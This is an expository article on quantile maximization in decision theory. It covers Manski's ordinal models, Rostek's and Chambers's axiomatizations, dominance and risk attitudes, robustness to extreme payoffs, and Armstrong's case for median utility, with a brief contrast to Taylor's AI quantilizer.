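# Quantile maximization in decision theory and how it differs from quantilizers

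## What it means to choose by a quantile

Quantile maximization is a rule for choosing between options whose outcomes are uncertain. The standard rule in decision theory, expected utility maximization, scores each option by the average of what it might yield, weighted by probability. A quantile maximizer instead picks the option that is highest at one chosen point in the spread of possible results, such as the median. Economists have studied the rule since the 1980s as a model of rational choice.

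A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed for AI systems in 2015, is a different rule with a similar name. It ranks the actions in some distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top few percent, according to *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked.

### Acts, lotteries and the rule

An act, in decision theory, is an option whose outcome depends on which state of the world is true. The example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) is cracking one more egg into an omelette: a fresh egg gives a large omelette, a rotten one a ruined omelette. A person's beliefs, which put a probability on each state, turn the act into a lottery, a list of outcomes with their probabilities. A cook who is 90 percent sure of the egg faces a large omelette with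 probability 0.9 and a ruined one with probability 0.1. A utility function then gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. The expected utility of the lottery is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by its probability:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The τ-quantile of a lottery, where τ (tau) is a number between 0 and 1, is the smallest value z such that the probability of getting z or less is at least τ. If you add up the probabilities of the outcomes from worst to best, the τ-quantile is the outcome at which the total first reaches τ. The median is the 0.5-quantile. A quantile maximizer has one fixed τ and chooses the option whose utility distribution has the highest τ-quantile.

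With finitely many outcomes, the τ-quantile is also the highest level that the lottery reaches or beats with probability greater than 1 − τ. So an agent with τ = 0.1 compares options by the highest level each will reach or beat with more than 90 percent probability, while an agent with τ = 0.9 requires a probability of only more than 10 percent.

### Three lotteries

Suppose utility equals the payoff. Lottery A pays 5 for sure. Lottery B pays 6 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. Lottery C pays 10,000 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing.

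| Lottery | Mean payoff | 0.25-quantile | Median | 0.995-quantile | Mean of ln(1+x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.79 |
| B | 3.6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1.17 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0.09 |

An expected utility maximizer chooses C, which yields nothing 99 times in 100. A quantile maximizer's choice depends on τ. Every quantile of A is 5. For B, the cumulative probability at the outcome 0 is 0.4, so the τ-quantile is 0 for τ up to 0.4 and 6 above that. For C, the cumulative probability at 0 is 0.99, so the τ-quantile is 0 for τ up to 0.99 and the prize above that. The quantile maximizer therefore chooses A for τ up to 0.4, B for τ above 0.4 and up to 0.99, and C for τ above 0.99.

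Replacing each payoff x with ln(1+x) squeezes large payoffs together but keeps them in the same order. A now has the highest mean by a wide margin, but no quantile choice changes. For example, the median of B is now ln 7, about 1.95, compared with 1.79 for A and 0 for C, so the median maximizer still chooses B.

Choosing B is odd in its own way, because the median maximizer gives up a certain 5 and accepts a 40 percent chance of nothing for one extra unit. It would do the same if B paid 5.01. It would still not choose C if C's prize were raised to ten billion, because rare outcomes, including disasters, do not move the median.

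### Manski's model and ordinal utility

Charles Manski (1986), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, asked whether a worthwhile model of rational choice could use only the ranking of outcomes, with no other information about utility. *Theory and Decision* published the working paper in 1988, and later authors usually date quantile maximization to that year. Manski started from the view that any pattern of choice is rational if it fits some consistent ranking of probability distributions over outcomes. On this view, expected utility is one tightly specified model among others.

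Utility is ordinal when only the order of its numbers matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* compares such numbers to the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, on which talc scores 1 and topaz 8 because topaz scratches talc. Any other numbers in the same order would work as well. Utility is cardinal when the relative sizes of the gaps between numbers also matter, as on a thermometer. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit preserves those relative sizes, but stretching one part of the scale and squeezing another does not. Expected utility needs cardinal numbers, which is why the logarithm could change the option that maximizes it from C to A.

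Manski's first proposition is that a strictly increasing transformation of utility doesn't change how a quantile maximizer ranks options. Let F(t) be the probability that an option's utility u is at most t, and let m be a strictly increasing function. Then m(u) is at most m(t) exactly when u is at most t, so both events have probability F(t). The cumulative probability therefore reaches τ at the same outcome, and if the τ-quantile of u is z, the τ-quantile of m(u) is m(z). Since m is increasing, the option with the larger z also has the larger m(z).

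Manski stated this for every strictly increasing m, which is slightly too broad. With continuous distributions, m must also take the lower value wherever it jumps, or the transformation can break a tie. Lotteries with finitely many outcomes don't need this condition.

A quantile maximizer can choose among outcomes that can be ranked but not measured. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, gives careers, letter grades and online ratings as examples. To apply expected utility to letter grades, someone must first decide how much better an A is than a B, and that arbitrary decision may determine the choice.

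### Dominance, ties and a sequence of quantiles

One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to exceed every level, and the dominance is strict if it is more likely to exceed some level. Manski regarded respect for dominance as perhaps the most basic test of a reasonable rule, and proved that a quantile maximizer never strictly prefers the dominated option. If each option's probabilities are added up from the worst outcome to the best, the dominated option's running total is never lower than the other's, so it reaches τ at the same level or a lower one. The dominated option therefore cannot have the higher τ-quantile.

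An agent that maximizes a quantile does not always prefer an option that dominates another. Let D pay 5 with probability 0.9 and 50 with probability 0.1. D never pays less than A and sometimes pays ten times as much, yet for every τ up to 0.9 both have a τ-quantile of 5, so the agent is indifferent between them. Manski showed that the agent strictly prefers the dominating option exactly when that option's probability of yielding no more than the other's τ-quantile is below τ. For D against A, that probability is 0.9.

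How often such ties arise depends on the distributions. If two smooth cumulative distribution curves touch at one point and one lies below the other everywhere else, only the agent whose τ equals the height of that point is indifferent. If both curves jump at the same value, as those of A and D do at 5, agents with a range of τ values may be indifferent.

Manski's remedy was to give the agent a list of quantiles instead of one. The agent compares options by the first quantile on the list and, if they tie, moves down the list until it reaches a quantile on which they differ. If the list starts with the median and then the 0.95-quantile, A and D tie at a median of 5, and D wins on the 0.95-quantile, 50 to 5. The remedy rests on the theorem that one distribution strictly dominates another exactly when all its quantiles are at least as high and at least one is higher. Levy and Kroll proved this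 in 1978, and Manski and Tetenov (2023) restate it in *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance*.

The list has to include a quantile at which A and D differ. An agent who checked only the median and then the 0.7-quantile would still be indifferent between them. A list that runs through all the fractions between 0 and 1 always suffices, because two distributions that differ at one quantile also differ at the quantiles just below it. The amended rule still uses only the ranking of outcomes, but it lets the smallest gain at the first quantile outweigh any gain at the later ones.

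### Risk

In expected utility theory, the shape of the utility function determines a person's attitude to risk. A concave function, which flattens as outcomes improve, makes the person risk-averse. Concavity is a cardinal property, and it doesn't affect a quantile maximizer's choices. A quantile maximizer's attitude to risk depends on τ instead, but to show this Manski first needed a definition of risk that does not refer to means.

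An option's cumulative distribution curve shows, for each level of utility, the probability of getting that level or less. Manski called option g riskier than option f if the curve of f crosses that of g once, from below. The curve of f is then no higher than that of g below some level s, and no lower from s onward. So g is at least as likely as f to fall short of any level below s, and at least as likely to exceed any level above it.

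Under this definition, B is riskier than A, and C is riskier than B. A's curve stays at 0 until the payoff reaches 5 and then jumps to 1, while B's stays at 0.4 from 0 until 6, so the two cross at 5. B's curve crosses C's at 6. The usual definition in expected utility theory, which Manski took from Rothschild and Stiglitz, cannot compare any of these lotteries because it applies only to options with the same mean.

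Manski backed the definition with a construction. It pairs a random result from the safer option with a second random number, then replaces the result with the smaller of the two if the result is s or less, and with the larger if it is above s. This can only lower the low results and raise the high ones. When the two curves have the same height at s, one option is riskier than the other in Manski's sense exactly when some such operation turns the safer distribution into the riskier one.

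A higher τ means more appetite for risk. Manski and Mullahy (2025), in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, give the argument in its simplest form. Suppose two continuous, strictly increasing curves cross once, at height p. The safer option's curve lies to the right below that height, so the safer option has the higher quantile for every τ < p. The two options tie at τ = p, and the riskier option has the higher quantile for every τ > p. So if one agent takes the riskier option, every agent with a higher τ who ranks the outcomes the same way takes it too. If the curves have jumps, the switch comes at the riskier curve's height at the crossing, which is 0.4 between A and B and 0.99 between B and C.

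*A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation* (2026) concludes that the utility function is irrelevant to a quantile maximizer's attitude to risk. A quantile maximizer with τ = 0.3 is at least as cautious as one with τ = 0.6 over every pair of distributions that cross once. Expected utility maximizers can't always be ranked this way, since one may be more cautious over small sums and the other over large ones. The two quantile maximizers can have different tastes, because the definition applies to distributions of utility, regardless of which outcomes produce them. Manski saw no compelling reason to call any particular τ risk-neutral, including the median.

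τ can also be understood as an attitude to forecasting errors. Suppose an agent must summarize an option by one predicted utility, and the penalty is 1 − τ times the error if the prediction is too high and τ times the error if it is too low. The τ-quantile is a prediction that minimizes the expected penalty. At τ = 0.1, the penalty for an overestimate is nine times the penalty for an underestimate of the same size, so the agent forecasts low. Similarly, the mean is the prediction that minimizes the expected squared error.

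The price of risk is also simple to calculate. If utility is money and the agent can have a sum s for certain, the price is the cut in s that would make the agent indifferent between the sure sum and a gamble. This equals s minus the gamble's τ-quantile. For an agent with τ = 0.25, the price is 5, because A's sure 5 would have to fall to 0 before B was equally good. For a median maximizer, the price is −1, because the sure payment would have to rise to 6.

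### The extremes: maxmin and maxmax

Manski kept τ strictly between 0 and 1. Rostek included both ends and showed that they give two rules long familiar to decision theorists. At τ = 1, the quantile is the smallest value that the outcome is certain not to exceed, which is the best outcome with positive probability. Ranking options by this quantile is the maxmax rule, which chooses the option whose best possible outcome is highest.

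The ordinary definition fails at τ = 0, because every number, however low, meets the condition that the probability of getting that number or less is at least 0. Rostek therefore defined the 0-quantile separately, as the upper limit of the values z for which the probability of getting z or less is zero. This is the worst outcome with positive probability, so ranking options by it gives the maxmin rule, which chooses the option with the best worst case. Among the three lotteries, maxmin selects A, whose worst case is 5 against 0 for the others, and maxmax selects C. Both rules ignore how likely the possible outcomes are. Rostek remarks that a maxmin agent would not invest or drive, and offers the quantiles in between as less extreme alternatives to the two rules.

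### A threshold in place of a quantile

Manski's paper contains a second model, the "utility mass" model, which he traced back at least to Harald Cramér in 1930. The agent fixes a critical level of utility and maximizes the probability of exceeding it. It chooses A when the level is 4, B when it is 5, and C when it is 100. A quantile maximizer instead fixes a probability and compares utility levels. The main results for quantile maximization also hold for the utility mass model: only the ranking of outcomes matters (provided the critical level is transformed along with the utilities), the agent respects weak dominance but not always strict dominance, and a higher critical level makes the agent more willing to take risks. Kenneth Arrow had pointed out that the model is formally a case of expected utility, with a utility of 1 above the critical level and 0 elsewhere.

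### What Manski did not claim

Manski thought the atmosphere around expected utility "highly charged" and was careful to limit his claims. He presented each of his two models as a possible way of being rational, not as better than expected utility. He also did not offer them to explain the known cases in which people violate expected utility theory, and thought it quixotic to expect any model so simple to do so.

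He judged expected utility and quantile maximization equally easy to use overall. Expected utility is easier to apply to lotteries whose prizes are themselves lotteries, because the mean of the whole is the weighted average of the means of the parts, and quantiles lack this property. Quantiles are easier to use in search problems. Suppose a person pays c for each of n independent draws and keeps the best one. If H(w) is the probability that a single draw is at most w, the best of n is at most w with probability H(w)ⁿ. For a continuous, strictly increasing H, the τ-quantile of the net gain is therefore w − cn, where H(w) = τ^(1/n). The mean of the best draw depends on n and H in a much more complicated way.

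Manski began with the quantile and worked out what maximizing it implies. He did not offer axioms, meaning conditions on a person's preferences from which the rule would follow. Axioms came more than twenty years later. *Spectral Aggregation of Quantile Preferences* (2026) credits Chambers (2009) with axioms for quantiles as summaries of distributions, and Rostek with axioms for the preferences of an agent who maximizes a quantile.

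## Rostek's axioms for quantile maximization

An axiomatization starts from an agent's preferences between acts, with no assumptions about its probabilities or utilities. It consists of conditions on those preferences, called axioms, and a proof that an agent satisfies all of them exactly when it chooses as if it held certain beliefs and followed a certain rule. Anyone who rejects the rule must then reject at least one axiom, and an experimenter can look for choices that violate one.

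The statistician Leonard Savage axiomatized expected utility maximization in 1954. In his framework, an event is a set of states, such as all those in which it rains. From axioms about preferences between acts, Savage derived a unique probability for each event and a cardinal utility for each outcome, such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. Under his best-known axiom, the sure-thing principle, the preference between two acts that have the same outcomes on some event does not depend on what those outcomes are.

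Rostek worked in Savage's setting and kept two of his axioms unchanged, Ordering and Non-Degeneracy. Ordering requires that the agent can compare any two acts and that its preferences are transitive, so if f is at least as good as g, and g is at least as good as h, then f is at least as good as h. Non-Degeneracy requires that the agent strictly prefers at least one act to another. An agent indifferent between all acts would reveal nothing about its beliefs. Rostek dropped the sure-thing principle and added three new axioms.

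### Pivotal Monotonicity

Suppose a student thinks that an exam will be on algebra with probability 0.3, geometry with probability 0.4 or statistics with probability 0.3. One study plan would earn a D on algebra, a B on geometry and an A on statistics. If the student maximizes the median, the plan is worth a B, because the probability of a B or lower is 0.7 and the probability of a D is 0.3. Geometry is the pivotal event, which means that its outcome determines the plan's value.

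Pivotal Monotonicity requires every act to have such an event, which the agent must not treat as impossible and on which the act must have a single outcome. The outcomes elsewhere can then change freely, as long as none crosses the pivotal outcome. The student would be indifferent if the D on algebra became an F or a C and the A on statistics became a B. If the algebra grade rose to an A, however, it would cross the pivotal outcome. The probability of a B or less would then be 0.4, and the plan would be worth an A.

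The axiom also requires that improving the pivotal outcome improves the act. If the student got a C in geometry instead of a B, and each of the other two grades stayed on the same side of C, the plan would be worse. Savage required that a better outcome on any event of positive probability improve the act. A quantile maximizer violates that requirement, since raising the student's D to a C doesn't improve the plan.

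The pivotal event depends on the agent as well as the act. For the same study plan, it is algebra if τ is at most 0.3, geometry if τ is above 0.3 and at most 0.7, and statistics if τ is above 0.7. Neither τ nor probabilities appear in the axiom, and it does not specify how the pivotal events of different acts are related, which Rostek needed the other axioms to establish.

An agent therefore always values an act exactly as much as one of the act's possible outcomes. The student is indifferent between the plan and a guaranteed B. An expected utility maximizer often values a gamble somewhere between its outcomes. For example, it might value an equal chance of 0 or 10 the same as a sure 4.

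Rostek proved that, given Ordering and Non-Degeneracy, Pivotal Monotonicity is equivalent to the condition that replacing the outcomes of two acts while preserving the order of those outcomes never reverses the preference between the acts. Manski had derived this ordinal property from the quantile rule, whereas Rostek assumed it.

A similar condition appears in work on numerical measures of risk. Bellini and Peri (2021), in *An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles*, call a measure local if its value doesn't change when probability moves around entirely above that value or entirely below it. Fadina, Liu and Wang (2021), in *One axiom to rule them all*, describe locality as a numerical counterpart of Pivotal Monotonicity. Locality also holds for a wider family in which the level τ can vary with the outcome, so it doesn't single out the quantiles. Fadina and colleagues obtain ordinary quantiles by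 adding four standard conditions, including that adding a fixed sum to every outcome adds the same sum to the value.

### Comparative Probability and Event Continuity

Comparative Probability concerns two events, E and F, that cannot both happen. Take two acts that differ only in that the first gives a good outcome on E and a bad one on F, while the second does the reverse. If the agent strictly prefers the first act, changing the outcomes that the acts share outside E and F may make the agent indifferent, but it must not make the agent strictly prefer the second. This is because a strict preference between the acts shows which event the agent thinks more likely, and that judgement should not depend on what happens elsewhere.

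Event Continuity replaces a stronger axiom of Savage's. Savage required that if an agent strictly prefers one act to another, then for any given outcome, the states can be divided into finitely many pieces such that changing either act to that outcome on any one piece preserves the preference. A median maximizer violates this. It prefers a sure 5 to an act that pays 0 or 10 with probability 0.5 each, whose median is 0. But changing the 0 to 10 on a piece of any positive probability raises the median to 10 and reverses the preference.

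Rostek's version applies only to acts with two outcomes, a prize and something worse. If the agent strictly prefers one such act to another, it must still prefer that act after the act loses its prize on a small enough additional set of states. A quantile maximizer with τ strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies this because it values an act at the prize only if the probability of missing the prize is below τ, so that probability can rise slightly without changing the act's value. (A mirror-image condition covers agents that look only at the worst outcome, and some comparisons with impossible events.) For agents with τ strictly between 0 and 1, the axiom requires infinitely many states, since otherwise the additional sets could not be made small enough.

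### Why simple bets do not reveal beliefs

Savage inferred an agent's beliefs from its choices between bets. If an agent prefers a bet on event E to a bet on event F with the same prize, it considers E more likely. This method fails for a quantile maximizer. Let E, F and G be mutually exclusive events with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.25, and let each bet pay 10 if its event occurs and 0 otherwise.

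| The bet wins on | Probability of winning | Median payoff |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0.3 | 0 |
| F | 0.2 | 0 |
| E or G | 0.55 | 10 |
| F or G | 0.45 | 0 |

A median maximizer is indifferent between betting on E and betting on F, since the median outcome of both bets is a loss. It is also indifferent between bets that win with probability 0.7 and 0.9. In general, a quantile maximizer values every bet that wins with probability above 1 − τ as a sure win and every other bet as a sure loss. Applying Savage's method to all its choices between simple bets would therefore sort events into only two classes, those it treats as certain and those it treats as impossible.

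Savage's proof also requires that adding the same disjoint event to two events leaves their ranking unchanged. The agent in the table violates this condition, because it ranks E and F equally but ranks "E or G" above "F or G". Rostek uses this kind of violation to define likelihood: E is more likely than F if there is some event G, disjoint from both, such that the agent would rather bet on "E or G" than on "F or G". Adding G moves both bets close to the point where the agent's valuation switches, so a small difference between E and F can put them on opposite sides. Comparative Probability ensures that no other choice of G gives the opposite answer.

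The method works directly only for small events, roughly those with probability no greater than the smaller of τ and 1 − τ. An agent with τ = 0.1 values a bet at its prize only if the probability of winning is above 0.9. If E and F have probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, only 0.5 remains outside them, so no G can bring either bet's probability of winning above 0.9. Rostek solved this by dividing large events into small ones. E can be split into three pieces of probability 0.1, and F into three of about 0.067. Adding a G with probability 0.82 to one piece of each raises the probabilities of winning to 0.92 and about 0.887, so the agent prefers the bet with the piece of E. The same holds for the other two pairs of pieces, so E is more likely than F.

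Rostek used these comparisons to construct a numerical probability for every event, and then recovered τ. To do this, one starts with an act that gives a prize in every state, divides the states into equally likely pieces, and replaces the prize with a worse outcome in one piece at a time. At some step, the value of the act drops from that of the prize to that of the worse outcome. For an agent with τ = 0.3, the drop comes at the third of 8 pieces, when the probability of losing the prize is 0.375, or at the fifth of 16, when it is 0.3125. As the pieces get smaller, the probability at the drop approaches τ.

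### The two theorems

Rostek's first theorem shows that if an agent satisfies the five axioms and doesn't always look at the worst outcome or always at the best, exactly one probability distribution over states represents the beliefs behind its choices. The probabilities are additive, meaning that when E and F exclude each other, the probability of "E or F" is the sum of their probabilities. Any event can also be divided so that one part has any chosen fraction of its probability.

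Such an agent is probabilistically sophisticated, meaning that it is indifferent between any two acts that give the same lottery under its beliefs. In the exam example, a second plan that earned an A on algebra, a B on geometry and a D on statistics would give the same lottery over grades as the first, because algebra and statistics are equally likely. The student is therefore indifferent between the two plans.

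The second theorem states that an agent satisfies the five axioms if and only if it maximizes the τ-quantile of utility for some τ from 0 to 1. The value of τ is unique, and so are the beliefs when τ is strictly between 0 and 1, but utility is only ordinal. The theorem requires a mild condition on the outcomes, which guarantees that numbers can represent their ranking. The condition holds, for instance, if there are finitely many outcomes or if the outcomes are sums of money. The first theorem doesn't require this condition, so an analyst can derive numerical beliefs from choices among outcomes that have no numerical utility.

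At τ = 0 and τ = 1, many beliefs fit the same choices, because maxmin and maxmax agents ignore how likely the possible outcomes are. Their choices reveal which events they consider possible, and that they consider an event more likely than a part of it when the remainder is possible. The choices don't reveal which of two mutually exclusive possible events they consider more likely. Rostek therefore represents the beliefs of such agents by a set of capacities. A capacity assigns each event a number from 0 to 1 and never assigns an event a lower number than a part of it, but the numbers need not add up as probabilities do.

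Rostek used these agents to question the definition of probabilistic sophistication. A maxmin agent satisfies it, yet is indifferent to swapping outcomes between any two mutually exclusive possible events, even if one is far more likely. The agent would still satisfy the definition if it evaluated each act with a different capacity. Rostek suggested that the definition should perhaps also require beliefs to be additive and unique.

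Mark Machina and David Schmeidler introduced probabilistic sophistication in 1992 to separate whether people hold probabilistic beliefs from whether they maximize expected utility. But a median maximizer violates most of their axioms, so it would not count as probabilistically sophisticated even though its choices fit a unique probability distribution. Soo Hong Chew and Jacob Sagi gave weaker conditions in 2006, based on pairs of events whose outcomes the agent is always willing to swap. Their result covers quantile maximizers with τ strictly between 0 and 1, but it assumes that such pairs exist, whereas Rostek proves that they do.

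### A test of additive beliefs

Without Comparative Probability, the other four axioms still imply that the agent maximizes a quantile with a unique τ, but its beliefs may be a non-additive capacity. The axiom's only effect is to make beliefs additive, and it has no effect at τ = 0 or 1. A quantile maximizer with 0 < τ < 1 that violates the axiom therefore has non-additive beliefs.

For example, an agent bets on the color of a ball drawn from an urn of 100. Fifty balls are red or black and fifty are yellow or green, each in unknown proportion. An agent who dislikes unknown odds may prefer a bet on red or black, which covers exactly 50 balls, to a bet on yellow or black, which could cover anywhere from 0 to 100. It may also prefer a bet on yellow or green to one on red or green. If its beliefs were additive, the first preference would mean that red is more likely than yellow, and the second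 that yellow is more likely than red. Comparative Probability rules out this pair of preferences because the two choices differ only in whether the shared winning color is black or green. Rostek saw a use for the test in survey research, where economists ask people for their expectations and need to know whether the answers behave like probabilities.

### Chambers's uniqueness result

In *An Axiomatization of Quantiles on the Domain of Distribution Functions* (2009), Christopher Chambers instead took the probabilities as given. Chambers considered rules that assign a number to every probability distribution and characterized the quantiles by three conditions. Ordinal covariance requires that if a strictly increasing, continuous function transforms every outcome, the same function transforms the rule's value. The rule must also respect weak stochastic dominance and satisfy a technical continuity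 condition.

Ordinal covariance rules out the mean. Lottery B from the previous section pays 0 with probability 0.4 and 6 with probability 0.6, so its mean is 3.6. An increasing function can leave 0 and 6 in place but move 3.6 to 4. Applying it to the payoffs does not change the lottery, since 3.6 is not a possible payoff, so the rule must still give 3.6. But ordinal covariance requires the value to be 4. The same argument excludes every number strictly between 0 and 6 as the value of B.

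Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022) use this argument as one step of a proof in the later version of *One axiom to rule them all*. In another step, they let p be the value that the rule assigns to the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. Every bounded distribution with a smooth, strictly rising cumulative curve is an increasing transformation of the uniform one, and the transformation carries p to the new distribution's p-quantile. The value of p therefore determines the rule for all these distributions. Ordinal covariance alone would still allow a rule that uses the 0.3-quantile for distributions without jumps and the 0.6-quantile for the rest. Chambers's other two conditions exclude such rules.

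Rostek describes quantiles as "essentially" the only ordinal rules that respect weak dominance. The word "essentially" is there because of ties. If a lottery pays 0 or 6 with equal probability, both 0 and 6 can count as the median, and the continuity condition determines which one is used. Defining the τ-quantile as the smallest qualifying value gives 0.

The result does not cover two of Manski's proposals. A rule that maximizes the probability of exceeding a fixed threshold is not ordinal in Chambers's sense, because a transformation can move outcomes across the threshold. An agent that compares lotteries by a list of quantiles, using each later one to break ties, satisfies strict dominance more often, but its preferences cannot be represented by assigning each lottery a single number. Suppose it compares medians first and then 0.95-quantiles. It prefers lottery D, which pays 5 with probability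 0.9 and 50 with probability 0.1, to a sure 5. Yet it prefers any sure payment above 5 to D, so no sure payment is exactly as good as D.

Fadina and colleagues reduced Chambers's three conditions to one by strengthening ordinal covariance to cover all continuous functions that never decrease, including those with flat stretches. They also proved a version for preferences, in which every option must be exactly as good as some sure payment. Their conditions do not require more to be better, so they also allow an agent that minimizes a quantile and one that is indifferent between all options.

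### Axioms for finitely many states

Rostek's axioms require infinitely many states, which is a drawback for models with only a few possible states in each period. *Static and dynamic quantile preferences* (de Castro and Galvao, 2022) axiomatizes quantile maximization for a finite set of states and then extends it to sequences of decisions. One motive was to separate tastes from beliefs, which ordinal utility makes possible.

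An earlier version, *Dynamic Quantile Models of Rational Behavior* (de Castro and Galvao, 2018), lists five axioms for the one-period case. Three standard axioms require the agent to rank all acts consistently, have continuous preferences, and never prefer an act that is worse in every state. The central axiom, ordinality, requires that applying the same increasing transformation to the outcomes of two acts never reverses the agent's preference between them.

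The fifth axiom, betting consistency, comes from Chambers and ensures that the agent's beliefs form a probability measure. Chambers's *Quantiles and Medians* shows that ordinality and monotonicity alone lead to quantiles with respect to a capacity, as Rostek's first four axioms do. Betting consistency compares two lists of bets of equal length. If every state wins at least as many bets on the first list as on the second, the agent must not strictly prefer each bet on the second list to its counterpart on the first. The agent with the urn violates this axiom. Let the first list be "yellow or black" and "red or green", and the second "red or black" and "yellow or green". Every color wins exactly one bet on each list, yet the agent strictly prefers both bets on the second list to their counterparts on the first.

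With finitely many states, the agent's choices no longer determine its exact beliefs. If there are only two states, a median maximizer who assigns them probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 makes the same choices as one who assigns them 0.7 and 0.3, because in both cases the median outcome of any act is its outcome in the likelier state.

In the dynamic model, the agent values a plan by adding the utility of current consumption to a discounted τ-quantile of the plan's future value:

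V = u(c₀) + β Q_τ[V₁]

Here c₀ is current consumption, β is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and V₁ is the uncertain value of the plan from the next period on. The preferences are consistent over time. The agent's attitude to risk still depends only on τ, but the shape of u now matters because it determines how willing the agent is to trade consumption today for consumption later.

### Coherence without expected utility

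An agent can rank all acts consistently, and choose as if it held a unique probability distribution over states, without maximizing expected utility. Anyone arguing for expected utility therefore has to defend something stronger than these two conditions, such as the sure-thing principle.

Rostek's theorems show that the axioms are equivalent to quantile maximization, not that the rule is wise. Anyone who objects to the rule must therefore reject at least one axiom, most likely Pivotal Monotonicity. A student who cares whether an algebra exam would end in a D or an F rejects that axiom, and the proofs give the student no reason to stop caring.

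## What the rule is robust to and what it ignores

A student who maximizes their median grade doesn't care whether their worst grade is a D or an F. Similarly, a quantile maximizer can badly misjudge the size of extreme payoffs and still make the same choice. It can also choose between options whose payoffs have no mean. But small errors about probability can change its choice.

### Extreme payoffs and fat tails

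Lottery A pays 5 for sure, B pays 6 with probability 0.6, and C pays 10,000 with probability 0.01. If C's prize is really 100 and someone added two zeros by mistake, then C's mean is 1, not 100, and an expected utility maximizer who trusted the wrong figure would have chosen the worst of the three. C's median is 0 with either prize.

Some distributions have such fat tails that they have no finite mean. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The payoff is 2 if this happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each length of the game adds 1 to the expected payoff, so the expected payoff is infinite, but the median is 2 and the 0.9-quantile is 16. The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve that occurs in physics, has no mean, not even an infinite one, but its median is the center of the bell. Rostek names non-life insurance,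 finance and the study of incomes as fields where the lack of a finite mean causes practical problems.

Small errors about probability, however, can change which option the rule picks. If B's chance of paying 0 rises from 0.49 to 0.51, its mean barely changes, from 3.06 to 2.94, but its median falls from 6 to 0. A median maximizer who cannot tell these two probabilities apart doesn't know whether B is better or worse than a sure 5.

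### Misreporting

Quantiles can also remove the incentive to exaggerate. In one of Rostek's examples, a planner asks N citizens how dense a highway network they want, from 0 to 1. Each citizen has an ideal density and likes a network less the further it is from that ideal. The ideals are private, and all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely. The planner announces in advance whether the density will be set to the mean or the median of the answers.

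Suppose the mean of ten citizens' answers decides, and each citizen expects the other nine answers to average 0.5. A citizen whose ideal is 0.52 then reports 0.7, which brings the expected mean to 0.52. Anyone whose ideal is above 0.55 reports 1, and anyone below 0.45 reports 0. If all ten want a highway density between 0.2 and 0.4, they all report 0 and get no highways. Exaggeration gets worse in larger groups because each answer has less effect on the mean. With 100 citizens, everyone reports 0 or 1 except those with ideals between 0.495 and 0.505.

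If the median report decides the outcome, honesty is never worse than lying. Suppose a citizen wants 0.6 and the median is lower. Reporting 1 cannot raise the median, because 0.6 is already above it, and reporting less than the median could only lower it. The same holds for other quantiles.

Rostek's planner wants to maximize the citizens' total welfare, and the ideal policy for that is the mean of their true preferences. But in Rostek's simulations, the median gave higher expected welfare at every population size, with the largest advantage in small groups.

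### One number, two thresholds

As the bets in the previous section showed, the rule ignores a prize whose probability is 1 − τ or less. If a lottery brings disaster with probability below τ and otherwise changes nothing, its τ-quantile is "no change", so the rule ignores the disaster too.

The two thresholds always add up to 1, so an agent can't lower both. With τ = 0.01, it takes account of a 1 percent risk of disaster but won't pay anything for a 99 percent chance of a prize. With τ = 0.9, it will pay for an 11 percent chance of a prize but ignores an 89 percent risk of disaster.

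At the median, both thresholds are 0.5, so a median maximizer ignores a tiny chance of a huge reward. Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for a little money and promises an astronomically large reward. If utility has no upper limit, the stranger can always name a reward large enough to outweigh its tiny probability, and an expected utility maximizer pays. A median maximizer refuses because it would almost certainly lose the money. It also ignores a 49 percent chance of ruin, because that probability is below 0.5.

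The second result is less extreme if the other outcomes vary. Suppose that, without ruin, an agent's income is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, so the median is 50. A 49 percent chance of ruin fills almost the whole lower half of the distribution and pushes the median down to about 2. The agent would pay a lot to remove this risk, but still nothing to make the ruin less severe.

### Armstrong's case for the median

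In *Median utility rather than mean?*, a 2015 post on the forum LessWrong, Stuart Armstrong argued that these faults matter less when an agent faces many decisions. His agent lists every policy it could follow over its whole life and picks the one with the highest median result, rather than making each decision separately.

The mean and the median of a distribution never differ by more than its standard deviation. When independent gambles of similar size add up, the standard deviation of the total grows more slowly than the number of gambles, so the gap between the median and the mean shrinks relative to the mean. Over 100 plays of C, the chance of no win is about 37 percent and the chance of at most one win is about 74 percent. The median number of wins is therefore one, which makes the median total 10,000, the same as the mean. The median totals for 100 plays of A and B are 500 and 360,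 so a median maximizer who must play one lottery 100 times ranks the three in the same order as an expected utility maximizer.

The agreement is looser if the agent can mix lotteries. The chance of winning C at least once passes 50 percent after only 69 plays. Playing C 69 times and A 31 times has a higher median total (10,155) than playing C 100 times, but its mean is only 7,055. Repetition also doesn't help with every distribution, since the average of many independent Cauchy draws is as spread out as a single draw.

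Armstrong applied the argument to seatbelts. If the lifetime risk of dying for lack of a seatbelt is below 50 percent, a median maximizer who considers only that risk never buckles up. Armstrong called this ridiculous, but pointed out that people face many other small risks of death, such as crossing the road without looking. Together, these would exceed 50 percent, so the agent would take precautions against most of them, stopping once the total was just under 50 percent. If it also considers injuries, it becomes more careful, because keeping the chance of any injury below 50 percent means avoiding many accidents, including fatal ones.

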